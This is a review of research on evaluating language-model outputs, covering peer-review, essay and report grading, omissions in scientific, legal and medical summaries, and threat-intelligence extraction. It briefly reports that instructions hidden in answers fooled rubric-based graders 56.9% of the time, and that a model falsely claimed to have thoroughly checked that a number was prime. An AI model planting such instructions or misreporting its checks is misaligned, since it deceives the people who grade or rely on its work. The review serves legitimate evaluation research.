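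Models do better on coverage. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, pooled the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised about each of 50 ICLR papers. GPT-5's reviews mentioned 52% of them, while a single human review mentioned 27% of those raised by the other reviewers. Across these papers and 31 from the journal *Nature Communications*, GPT-5 found 46% of the essential problems and 12% of the minor ones.

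Much of this advantage comes from length. GPT-5's ICLR reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for the human reviews. When the researchers compared equal numbers of criticisms, GPT-5 did about as well as one human reviewer. Authors still benefit from the full review's extra coverage, but someone has to work out which of the additional criticisms are sound.

Fichtl and colleagues also had GPT-5 grade the ICLR reviews on a seven-point scale. It gave its own reviews an average of 6.7, those by Qwen3-VL 5.8 and the human ones 3.5. Yet Qwen rated accepted papers barely higher than rejected ones, at 7.95 and 7.86. That gap of 0.09 points compares with 0.87 for GPT-5 and 1.53 for the humans. GPT-5 may favour its own writing, but that doesn't explain Qwen's high grade. GPT-5 gave both models' reviews near-perfect marks for understanding, coverage and constructive tone, none of which depended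 on whether the review reached a sensible verdict.

### What an essay's total score hides

Essay graders usually work from a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. When one group of essays gets most of its lead from a few criteria, its higher total can make it look better on all of them. Park and Han (2026) examined this in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, using a 100-point Korean rubric of 16 criteria. Three students of Korean language and literature scored six school pupils' essays and 24 essays by four older models, including GPT-4o.

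The models averaged 71.79 points and the pupils 53.44, a gap of 18.35. Some of the 16 parts of that gap were:

| Criterion | Models' lead over pupils (points) |
|---|---|
| Spelling and other written norms | +4.72 |
| Suitable register | +3.47 |
| Complete paragraphs | +2.47 |
| Use of evidence | +2.06 |
| Creative expression | −0.75 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | −1.18 |
| Creative content | −3.06 |

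The first two criteria make up 44.7% of the gap. Every reader gave every model essay full marks for spelling, so spelling marks could not distinguish good model essays from weak ones. The rubric also gives half its points to expression, while the national framework it draws on gives expression 10 points out of 45.

The models would still lead by about 10 points without spelling and register, and they also scored higher on evidence. The pupils' lead in creativity is uncertain because the readers agreed poorly on those criteria. The study is weak evidence about pupils in general, since it used only six pupils' essays and its readers had helped write the rubric after learning which earlier essays came from models. It does show that a total can combine criteria readers agree on with criteria they barely agree on.

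### Scoring coverage, depth and support separately

A research report can address every part of a question and still analyse none of them well. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compares nine commercial and open research systems on 40 questions, therefore scores reports on five separate qualities. Evidence and coverage of what the user asked for each count for 30% of the total, readability for 20%, and reasoning and synthesis (how well the findings come together) for 10% each.

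| System | Coverage | Evidence | Reasoning | Synthesis | Readability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 93.1 | 86.1 | 74.8 | 73.7 | 72.4 | 83.1 |
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 93.6 | 83.6 | 82.6 | 78.8 | 66.6 | 82.6 |
| Kimi Researcher | 90.9 | 76.6 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 74.5 | 78.9 |
| Claude Research | 86.7 | 69.6 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 45.3 | 66.9 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 81.3 | 46.1 | 35.5 | 27.7 | 33.4 | 51.2 |

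ChatGPT and LongCat have nearly the same total score, but LongCat's reports are better reasoned, while ChatGPT's are more readable and have better evidence. Coverage scores vary much less than reasoning scores. Gemini's reports covered most of what users asked for but still came near the bottom for reasoning. The scoring method explains some of that difference, because a judge rates coverage on its own scale but rates reasoning by comparing reports with each other, which forces some to score low.

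*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) covers three parts of logical support, which are whether a reader can trace a report's argument, follow each step and verify its conclusions. Verifying a conclusion requires relevant evidence, an explicit link from the evidence to the conclusion, and honest limits on the claim. Suppose the writer of a report on the invented break-in notes that 36 hours of logs are missing and concludes that the case should stay open. The writer has given evidence but also needs to explain that nobody can rule out a theft of data during those hours, which links the evidence to the conclusion.

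### Do judges reward length and polish?

Zhao and colleagues tested this on 300 comparisons by changing a report's surface features while keeping its logic the same. Judges often preferred the altered version. Adding length worked most consistently. More visible structure and the mere appearance of evidence also swayed some judges, while cautious wording had the least effect.

Human graders have similar weaknesses. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade open-ended legal answers, cites studies in which grades rose with length, legal jargon and neat handwriting. A model judge that agrees with human grades may therefore have picked up the same biases. Human graders also disagree with each other. When 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 German practice exams, the highest and lowest marks for the same exam were 6.47 points apart on average, on an 18-point scale.

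### Criteria written for the task

One remedy is to replace "How good is this answer?" with specific questions, so that padding can't make up for missing content. For the break-in, a grader might ask whether the answer mentions the missing logs, mentions the unpatched server, and explains why each matters.

Criteria help people agree when they compare reports. In *ReportLogic*, annotators working without criteria reached an agreement (kappa) of 0.37. General definitions of good logic raised it to 0.67, and criteria written for each pair of reports raised it to 0.71, so most of the gain came from the general definitions.

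Marking guides often help model graders too. Nagl reports that GPT-5's agreement with human graders on German criminal law exams rose from a weighted kappa of 0.31 to 0.60 when it received the marking scheme and a sample solution. In public law it rose from 0.58 to 0.91. But the same materials made GPT-5.1 agree less with the human graders. On four American law exams, the correlation between GPT-5's marks and the professor's was 0.78 to 0.93 when GPT-5 had the professor's rubric and 0.66 to 0.80 when it did not. Making the model score each part of the rubric separately brought no further improvement.

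A grader following a rubric can also miss an error that should decide the grade. In a Polish exam for a public procurement appeals board, the examiners failed three model-written judgments for fundamental mistakes, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. An LLM judge that had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90. Three judgments are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a grader working from a list of points to award will tend to pass such an answer unless the list also includes the mistakes that should fail it.

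Legal questions often have more than one defensible answer, and a rubric built around one solution may lead to low scores for the others. Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic legal grader for this problem. Automatic graders that use rubrics are also easy to manipulate. Attacks that hid instructions in the answer succeeded 56.9% of the time across several graders.

### Grading the method as well as the result

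The last column of the shortcut table is a simple way to combine the two. Ren and colleagues call it derivation-adjusted accuracy:

DAA = average of C × (1 − H)

C is 1 if the answer is correct and H is 1 if the solution takes a shortcut, so DAA counts only correct answers reached without a shortcut. If a model gets 48 of 100 questions right but takes a shortcut in 10 of those 48, its accuracy is 48% and its DAA is 38%.

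Checking each step for mistakes is a poor way to judge whether a solution takes a shortcut. A step checker tested on correct solutions flagged 85% of those with shortcuts, but also 53% of the sound ones. A numerical search can skip the intended derivation without making an error, and a sound derivation may contain a harmless slip.

A grader must be able to do the work to judge the method. In one solution, a model claimed to have thoroughly checked that a number was prime. The automatic auditor accepted the claim, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number equals 23² × 1867. The final panel missed 56% of the shortcuts that experts found in chemistry and 24% of those in mathematics.

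For legal answers, Nagl proposes that the grader quote the passage that earns each point and a program check that the quotation appears in the answer. This would catch invented quotations, but it can't show that the passage deserves the point, since a candidate may state a rule only to reject it. The grader also has to avoid punishing one mistake twice. If a candidate gets the first question wrong but reasons correctly from that conclusion, the later steps should still earn credit.

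### Comparing answers in pairs

Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than scoring either one. In a test Nagl describes, practising attorneys judged legal answers written at three levels of quality. Their pairwise choices closely matched the intended order (a rank correlation of 0.91), but their rubric scores barely did (0.15). GPT-5.4's correlations were 0.38 with pairs and 0.20 with the rubric. The prompts used to generate the answers raised or lowered every aspect of quality together, which probably made the answers easier to compare than real work.

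Wu and colleagues score reports individually for coverage and compare them in pairs for reasoning and synthesis. Their method agreed with human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs of reports. A judge that read both reports and chose one agreed on 67, so their method has little proven advantage here. It also failed to recognise any of the seven ties.

A preference also only ranks one report above another. It doesn't show whether the better report is still shallow or what it is missing. The order in which judges see the reports can affect their choice too. When *CompareDR* swapped the order, the winner changed in about 6.5% of judgments, so it runs each comparison both ways and averages the results.

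### Planting flaws that a grader should catch

All these methods need testing too, and agreement with people is a weak test when people disagree with each other. An alternative is to plant errors in good answers and check whether the method detects them, as was done to test VERA's checks.

In the *CompareDR* study, an AI coding agent revised 40 reports to make them better, worse or different without a change in quality, and people confirmed the results. The combined method detected 32 of the 40 improvements but only 19 of the 40 deteriorations. Scoring each report individually on the same criteria detected 6 improvements and 14 deteriorations. These figures somewhat overstate accuracy, because the researchers chose the threshold for a tie on the same revisions.

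Zhao and colleagues inserted one logical defect at a time into reports. As a judge, OpenAI's o3 was prone to preferring the damaged report when the defect was a missing link between evidence and conclusion, or a break between neighbouring sentences. The researchers suggest that models trained to reason fill such gaps themselves and so miss them.

Nagl lists similar tests for legal graders. An empty answer or a copy of the facts should score close to zero. Padding should not raise the score, removing the decisive reason should lower it, and a defensible alternative should still receive full credit where it did before. Passing these tests would show only that the grader can handle the flaws that the test designers thought to include.

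Researchers could test peer reviewers the same way, by inserting a serious error into a sound paper and seeing which ones find it. The three peer-review studies above instead use human reviews and decisions as the standard, so a model gets no credit for finding a real flaw that every human reviewer missed.

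## What do summaries leave out, and why?

Summaries are easier to grade than essays or peer reviews in one respect, because the grader can compare them with their source. Researchers have made this comparison for summaries of scientific papers, court opinions and medical records. In most of these studies, models left out important content more often than they added false content, although the counts depend heavily on what the researchers thought a summary had to include.

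### Qualifiers in scientific findings

A qualifier limits a claim, for example by naming the dose, the patients or the length of a trial. When a summary drops one, the claim becomes broader than the evidence for it. According to one medical abstract, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim about safety.

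*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) found this and many similar cases by comparing 4,900 summaries from ten models with the originals. The models summarised 200 abstracts from scientific and medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles. A conclusion counted as generalised if it described a whole group without saying how many of its members it applied to, put a past result in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, had such a conclusion. The "accuracy prompt" told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

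| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because no Claude model differed significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 generalised conclusions, compared with 20 in the abstracts. That difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064), so it may well be real.

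The best-known result concerns the 100 full articles, which experts had already summarised in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The paper describes model summaries as nearly five times as likely as the expert summaries to contain a generalised conclusion. This figure, 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70), is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in likelihood when the outcome is common. For example, if 40% of the expert summaries had a generalised conclusion, their odds would be 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 3.23, or 76% of model summaries, which is about twice the expert rate. The odds ratio also varied greatly between models, from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to 29 for DeepSeek.

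Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified, and some of the changes they counted are harmless. One summary, for instance, turned a finding that coffee "did not" cause more irregular heartbeats into one that it "does not". They tested the newest of their models in March 2025, so current models may behave differently.

### Arguments in court opinions and scientific papers

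A summary of a court opinion should give the question before the court, the ruling and the reasons for it. Elaraby and Litman (2026), in *ARC*, measure how much of this survives. They start with sentences that people have labelled as issues, reasons or conclusions. GPT-4o splits each one into single facts, and an LLM judge marks each fact as covered, missing or wrong in the summary. The scores are then

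ARC_role = facts correctly covered / all facts in that argument
ARC_score = average of ARC_role over all required arguments

In one example, a court upheld a warrant to search a house. The model's summary covered one of three facts about the issue, one of three about the reason, and everything in the conclusion, so its score, the average of the three, was about 0.56. The summary left out that the police were looking for weapons and that the case involved an attempted robbery.

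Elaraby and Litman tested eight open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. On 1,049 Canadian court opinions, the best model scored 0.725 and the human summaries scored 0.982. The human score is probably inflated, because the required arguments seem to come from the human summaries. The second test used 40 computer graphics papers, for which annotators had separately rated each sentence's relevance. There the human summaries scored 0.81 to 0.84, depending on the judge, and the best model scored 0.80 to 0.81. The models also had an advantage on the papers, because their target length matched the longest of three human summaries.

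Missing facts far outnumbered wrong ones. Across all the court opinions, the largest model left out 28.7% of the required facts and got 3.1% wrong.

The models covered conclusions best and issues worst. To compare the roles, Elaraby and Litman use a bias score that also allows for how common each role is:

β = (1 − ARC_role) / log(1 + the role's share of all arguments in the document)

A higher β means worse coverage. For the largest model, β was 0.97 for conclusions, 1.05 for reasons and 1.87 for issues. The formula gives rare roles a higher β at the same coverage. With natural logarithms, a role that is half covered has a β of 1.23 if it makes up half of the arguments and 2.74 if it makes up a fifth. Elaraby and Litman therefore also report results without this adjustment, to rule out rarity as the explanation. A lawyer who reads a summary without the issue learns how the court ruled, but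 may not be able to tell which other cases the ruling applies to.

### Facts in medical records

Medicine has the most counts of omissions, but they come from very different kinds of study. The 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations in 147 chart summaries that Lin and colleagues cite are from *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026). Ten physicians tried a summary tool in their hospital's record system and wrote comments, which two reviewers sorted by topic. So 46 is the number of comments about missing information, and nobody systematically searched the charts for omissions. Physicians can miss an omission if they don't know the chart well, so the comments probably understate the number of omissions. One summary did not mention that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes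 it covered did.

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), two trainee emergency doctors independently checked each of GPT-4's summaries of 100 visits against the original note. They found omissions in 47% of the summaries, hallucinations in 42% and other inaccuracies in 10%. The most common omissions were abnormal findings from the physical examination, such as a cut or a heart murmur, followed by scans, symptoms and details of treatment. Many of the hallucinations came from the study's set-up. In 15 cases, GPT-4 filled in words that the hospital had removed to protect patients' privacy.

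Most of the errors were minor, with an average potential for harm of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7. Two omissions, a stroke alert and an eye pressure measurement, scored 4, which means potential for permanent harm. The worst error was a hallucination that scored 6. The summary attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke, but the actual diagnosis was migraine.

AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation, have had several audits:

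- Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, had trainee doctors read scripts based on 11 real consultations to two products, then look for errors in the notes.
- Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played 14 simulated consultations to five products and marked the notes against lists of key facts.
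- *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* covers three ChatGPT-4 notes for each of 14 cases.
- *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports what physicians found in 356 drafts of their own patients' notes.
- Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put 142 consultations through three products. Claude Opus 5 proposed possible errors. It and GPT-5.5 then separately tried to refute those it had rated as important, and a third model settled disagreements.

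| Audit | Omissions as a share of all errors | Notes with an omission |
|---|---|---|
| *Using ChatGPT-4* | 86.3% | not given |
| Biro and colleagues | 83% and 54% | not given |
| Anderson and colleagues | 76.3% | not given |
| *Quality of Clinical Notes* | not given | 18% |
| Fox and colleagues | 23.1% | 15.4% |

The disagreement in the middle column may come more from the reviewers than from the scribes. When Fox and colleagues repeated part of their review with the same model but a more lenient instruction, the share of proposed errors that the model accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes had at least one confirmed error of any kind. Their main panel was strict, and it sometimes rejected an omission because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The figures in the last column, which are based on notes instead of errors, agree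 much more closely.

Some of the omitted facts were important. In the test by Anderson and colleagues, two of the five products left out a pregnant patient's allergy to aspirin. Newer models also omit a lot from longer records. Lin and colleagues ran their omission detector on Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries of 25 hospital stays and found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two clinicians confirmed as meaningful.

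Omissions are also the most common errors when models give medical advice, but here the missing content is something the model should have recommended, which may not appear in any source. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) used 100 cases based on real questions from primary care doctors to specialists. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9. A model made an error of omission if it failed to recommend an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommended one rated 3 or lower.

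Across 20 language models and four clinical search tools, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. However, the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the model had only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. All six models in *IatroBench* (2026) also had higher average scores for harm by omission than for harm by commission.

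### Does a length limit explain the losses?

The models' summaries had room for nearly all the required facts, because the target length for each was the length of the human summary of the same opinion, which contained nearly all of them. Every summary still has to leave something out. The court opinions averaged 4,382 words and their human summaries 273, or about one word for every 16 in the opinion.

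Comparisons between products give mixed evidence on whether shorter summaries leave out more. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, the scribe with the shortest notes (271 words on average) left out 34.1% of the key facts, while the other four (446 to 516 words) left out 13.3% to 18.7%. Among those four, however, the one with the shortest notes left out the least. GPT-4's emergency summaries were also much shorter than those of the older GPT-3.5 (medians of 235 and 370 words), yet slightly fewer of them had omissions (47% versus 50%). None of these studies changed only the length, so we can't tell from them how much of the loss is due to length.

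Input limits more certainly cause omissions, because a model can't summarise text it never receives. The chart tool that Kahl and colleagues studied ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023, and its notes and summary together had to fit in 8,192 tokens. Physicians made 27 comments about such limits, including one about a summary that covered only two notes. Current models have far larger context windows, but this won't prevent all omissions. Nearly half of GPT-4's summaries of the emergency notes left out something relevant, even though the notes had a median length of about 800 words and fitted easily.

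### Scattered content and its position

Models may leave out more when the important content is spread thinly through the source. Labelled arguments made up 7.66% of the text in the court opinions, while 74.14% of the text in the graphics papers contained at least one, and coverage was lower for the opinions. This fits the explanation but doesn't test it, because the two collections also differ in subject and in how people chose the required arguments.

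The evidence on position is also correlational. Elaraby and Litman matched each summary to the source sentences that shared the most words with it. The models drew mainly on the beginning and end of a document, as earlier studies had also found. Human summaries of the court opinions did not show this pattern, so models may neglect arguments in the middle that a lawyer would keep.

For the opinions, coverage tended to be lower when the required arguments came later, with correlations between −0.09 and −0.37. Several were not statistically significant, and the strongest accounts for only about 14% of the variation (0.37² ≈ 0.14). The graphics papers showed no consistent relationship. A linear correlation is also a poor test for neglect of the middle, because it measures only whether coverage rises or falls from the start of a document to the end. A proper experiment would move the same argument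 to different places in a document and check whether the summary still included it.

### Different ideas of what matters

A model can leave out a fact that was in its input and would have fit in the summary, because it treats the fact as unimportant. Models' preference for conclusions over issues suggests this, and that preference persisted when Elaraby and Litman compared arguments in similar positions. Lin and colleagues also found support for this when a small model trained on clinicians' past summaries predicted what clinicians would include better than GPT-5-mini did when asked. *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, an older study of intensive care, found that no model identified more than 40% of the events that specialists considered important.

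Models also disagree with each other about what is important. A second paper by Fox, Markham and colleagues, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), found that when two leading models graded how much the same clinical details mattered, their agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.177). With a written rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.662 on a larger set of details. Some omissions may therefore be avoidable if the prompt defines what counts as important. The chart tool instead used one fixed prompt for both emergency and primary care doctors, who look for different things in a record.

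Part of the loss looks like chance. If a settled preference explained all of it, a model would drop the same facts every time, but *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* reports significant differences in the number and type of errors between repeated notes on the same case. Across the five scribes, 59.9% of key facts were correct in some products' notes and missing or wrong in others', while only 4.3% were missing or wrong in all five. Scribes can also transcribe speech incorrectly, and about a fifth of the transcription errors that Anderson and colleagues found led to errors in the note.

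### Prompts and training

Prompts are the one cause here that researchers have tested by experiment, and their effects are hard to predict. Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but didn't test, that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the wording is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds by 76%.

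Wu and colleagues tried prompts that encouraged complete medical recommendations and included an example to follow. General-purpose models improved, but the clinical search tools got worse, perhaps because developers had already tuned the tools' instructions.

The role of training is still conjecture. Peters and Chin-Yee propose that people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable statements, so models learn to drop qualifiers. They point out that ChatGPT-4.5, still a preview when they tested it, generalised less than most other new models. One preview model is weak evidence, and companies train Claude models with feedback too. Feedback might also teach models to be brief. Model-written hospital summaries tend to be concise and incomplete, but no study described here compared models trained with and without a reward for brevity.

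### Human summaries also omit and distort

A model's omission rate is hard to interpret without the rate for people doing the same job. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians compared model-written and physician-written summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing which was which. The model's summaries had an average of 2.91 errors, and the physicians' had 1.82. The reviewers found the model's summaries more concise but less comprehensive, and gave both kinds about the same score for overall quality.

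Other comparisons give similar results. The table shows ratings out of 5, with averages in the first two rows and medians in the third.

| Documents | Completeness: model | Completeness: physicians | Conciseness: model | Conciseness: physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 discharge summaries, United States | 3.72 | 4.13 | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Emergency handoff notes | 4.00 | 4.16 | not given | not given |
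| 292 discharge summaries, Netherlands | 4.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.50 |

The handoff figures come from *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* and the Dutch ones from *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*. The total scores in the Dutch study were equal, so a hospital that looked only at them would miss the loss of content.

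In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, the model's summary got a higher average rating than the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it did not leave out important information.

Ratings like these depend on reviewers noticing what is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues instead compared 98 clinician-written notes with the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Of the 1,030 discrepancies in the first collection, material or not, 56% were missing facts. Clinicians also removed uncertainty, much as models do with scientific findings. One doctor told a patient "I think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

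That comparison used a demanding standard, since a good note can leave out much of what people said. Still, clinicians' notes are a poor reference for grading a model. If the model includes a fact that the clinician forgot, a test that treats the clinician's note as complete may count it as an error.

People can also leave out content that a model has given them. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians wrote treatment plans with and without AI help. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but they often left out appropriate recommendations the model made. If they had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both their own answers and the model's.

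## What gets lost when models condense security evidence?

Security teams rely on threat intelligence reports to learn about attacks on other organisations. Each report describes an attack so that others can recognise it, block it or check whether it has already reached them. Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026), in *A SoK for SoCs*, note that almost nobody releases the evidence behind such reports. Readers therefore can't recover what the writer left out, whereas a doctor who suspects that a discharge summary is incomplete can usually open the patient's record.

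A threat intelligence report has to preserve several kinds of content. Indicators of compromise are specific traces of an attacker, such as a network address, a file path or a file hash (a short code calculated from the file's contents that identifies it). Techniques describe what the attacker did, usually with a number from ATT&CK, a public catalogue run by MITRE. Defenders use the timeline to decide which part of their logs to search, and attribution names the group probably responsible. *Towards Effective Identification of Attack Techniques in Cyber Threat Intelligence Reports* (Nguyen, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) lists completeness, meaning enough context to understand a past attack, among five requirements for useful threat intelligence.

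The domain login-update.example hardly mattered to the manager in the invented break-in, but it would be important in such a report because other companies could search their own networks for it.

Models can lose such content when they extract items from a source into a list, or when they summarise the source in a shorter text. Most measurements in security come from extraction, so they are only indirect evidence about summaries.

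### Indicators in malware logs

Vasan and colleagues tested how well models extract signs of malicious activity from malware logs. They ran malware in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records everything a program does. The logs contain thousands of events, most of them ordinary operating system activity. Two analysts independently labelled the indicators, which were malicious files, settings and network traces, then discussed their disagreements. The test covered 45 logs with 1,472 labelled indicators, or about 33 per log.

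Three models had to list the indicators in each log. Each model ran three times, and an item counted only if it appeared in at least two runs. The researchers compared the models against two simple rules, one that lists every item in the log and one that lists only items the malware created or modified.

| Method | Items listed per log | Indicators found | False items | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
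| Rule: everything | 366 | 1,472 | 15,019 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Rule: created or modified | 80 | 1,472 | 2,115 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 365 | 105 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 363 | 145 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20 | 461 | 451 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

Vasan and colleagues write that a model returned roughly 10 items per log. That figure fits Claude and GPT-5.5, but the totals for GLM work out to about 20 items per log, half of them wrong.

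The rules' perfect recall is less impressive than it looks. The analysts could label only items that were in the log, so a rule that lists everything could not miss any. The created-or-modified rule could have missed some, but the analysts started from the sandbox software's annotations, which may also favour created or modified items.

### What each list would mean for an analyst

If an analyst shares Claude's list for an average log, other companies receive about eight real indicators and two false ones, and miss the other 25 real indicators. If the analyst shares the created-or-modified list instead, those companies receive all 33 real indicators along with 47 harmless items.

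Many recipients feed such lists straight into software that blocks everything on them. A harmless item causes false alarms at every company that blocks it, while a missing indicator means one fewer chance to detect the attack. Vasan and colleagues therefore put precision first, and for automatic blocking the model's list is clearly better. An analyst cleaning an infected computer needs to know everything the malware changed, and would be better off with the rule's list. The created-or-modified rule has an F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.37 to 0.39 for the models, but F1 doesn't account for these differences in purpose.

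A model that misses three quarters of the indicators may lose less than three quarters of the information, because many of the labelled items were nearly identical paths produced by one behaviour. If 20 of a log's 33 indicators are temporary files with different numbers in their names, a model that lists one of them has conveyed most of what matters but is scored as missing 19. The voting rule also lowered recall, because it discarded anything a model found only once.

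Neither point explains all of the loss. The models tended to report values that looked malicious and miss ordinary-looking ones, such as files that the malware had modified in a legitimate program's folder. To recognise those files, a model has to trace each one back to the event that changed it. Vasan and colleagues doubt that a model can do this in a single pass over thousands of events. They suggest, but have not tested, dividing the log into smaller pieces and checking candidates separately.

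### Techniques that the models missed

The models found far more of the labelled attack techniques than detection rules did. Sigma, an open library of detection rules, recognised 37 of the 254 techniques labelled in the same logs. Claude found 227 (89%), GPT-5.5 found 201 (79%) and GLM found 186 (73%). The models also reported between 74 and 161 techniques that the analysts had not labelled.

All three models missed masquerading, in which malware disguises itself as something legitimate, for instance by taking the name of a system program. The analysts had labelled it in 21 logs, and Claude missed it in at most 18 of them. Claude had 27 misses in total, and at least nine were of other techniques, because there were ten techniques that every model missed in some logs and wrongly reported in others. The models evidently contain knowledge of these techniques but apply it inconsistently when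 identifying evidence in a particular log.

The models seem to lose indicators and techniques when they have to select the evidence themselves. Vasan and colleagues also gave them finished findings from four attacks and asked for a file in STIX, a standard format for sharing threat intelligence, and every file contained all the techniques and indicators. But each model got 2 of 21 programs wrong when classifying them as malware or legitimate tools, and all three added false links, such as one between a file hash and the wrong program. GLM made 35 false links along with all 38 correct ones, while Claude made 14 and missed 4 of the correct ones.

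Redaction can also remove useful content. When the prompt put the victim's privacy first, GPT-5.5 removed all but one of 92 identifying details from four incident reports, but also removed 50 values that identified nobody. When the prompt put the report's usefulness first, the model left in 10 identifying details. Some details are both identifying and useful. For example, an internal network address can identify the victim and show the attacker's route.

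### Older tests on published reports

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 extracted information from 350 reports that analysts had written. The reports averaged about 3,000 words. Without examples or extra training, the models found 87% to 90% of the vulnerabilities, 74% to 83% of the methods of attack, and 72% to 77% of the campaigns, which they had to identify by group and starting date.

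These older models did much better than newer models did on the malware logs, probably because their task was easier. The author of a published report has already chosen what matters, and a vulnerability number such as CVE-2025-26633 is easy to spot.

The word "unreliable" in the title refers partly to inconsistency. Mezzi and colleagues repeated each task ten times and calculated an interval for each average score. For extraction, no interval was wider than 0.03, which suggests fairly stable performance. But the average can stay stable even when the answers change. For example, a model could find nine of ten vulnerabilities in every run but miss a different one each time.

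The other complaint was poor calibration: the model's confidence did not match its accuracy. The researchers could measure this only for GPT-4o, where the average gap was 13 to 28 percentage points, depending on the type of item. For example, a model that is 90% confident about a set of campaigns but gets 65% right has a gap of 25 points. A security team therefore couldn't safely use GPT-4o's confidence to decide which items to keep. Even perfect calibration would not reveal omissions, because a model assigns no confidence to items it never lists.

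### Accurate but thin accounts

*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on extraction and writing, using material from Microsoft's threat intelligence analysts. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and two versions of OpenAI models with extra security training, so the scores are dated. In the extraction task, no model found more than 23% of the labelled techniques. In the writing task, the models had to describe the attacker and the root cause for each of 412 articles.

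One output described the group WIRTE only as "an APT group linked to Hamas and the Gaza Cybergang". (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled attacker who stays in a network for a long time.) The experts also wanted to know that WIRTE had been active since at least 2018, who it usually attacked and how it got in. A typical comment on such text was "generally accurate but sparse".

An LLM judge rated the accounts for comprehensiveness from 1 to 5. Attacker profiles averaged between 1.1 and 3.2, depending on the model, and root causes between 3.4 and 4.6. The large apparent improvement in GPT-4o's profiles from extra training is doubtful, because the model's six ratings are all within 0.001 of o3-mini's, which looks like a copying error.

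A longer account can miss details that a shorter one includes. For an attack with the malware QBot, the model wrote one sentence saying that QBot used SVG image files to assemble its harmful code on the victim's device. The experts' much longer version covers QBot's history and usual methods but not the SVG files, so someone investigating this attack might learn more from the model's sentence. The experts also drew on background knowledge, so some of what the models left out was probably never in the article.

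A sparse summary can get a higher automatic score than one that analysts prefer. Chen and colleagues compared two summaries of an attack by the group Water Gamayun. Analysts preferred the longer one and called the other sparse. Yet the sparse summary scored 0.342 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference text's wording appears in the same order, while the preferred one scored 0.306. This is a single pair, but it shows that copied wording can raise the score more than useful context does.

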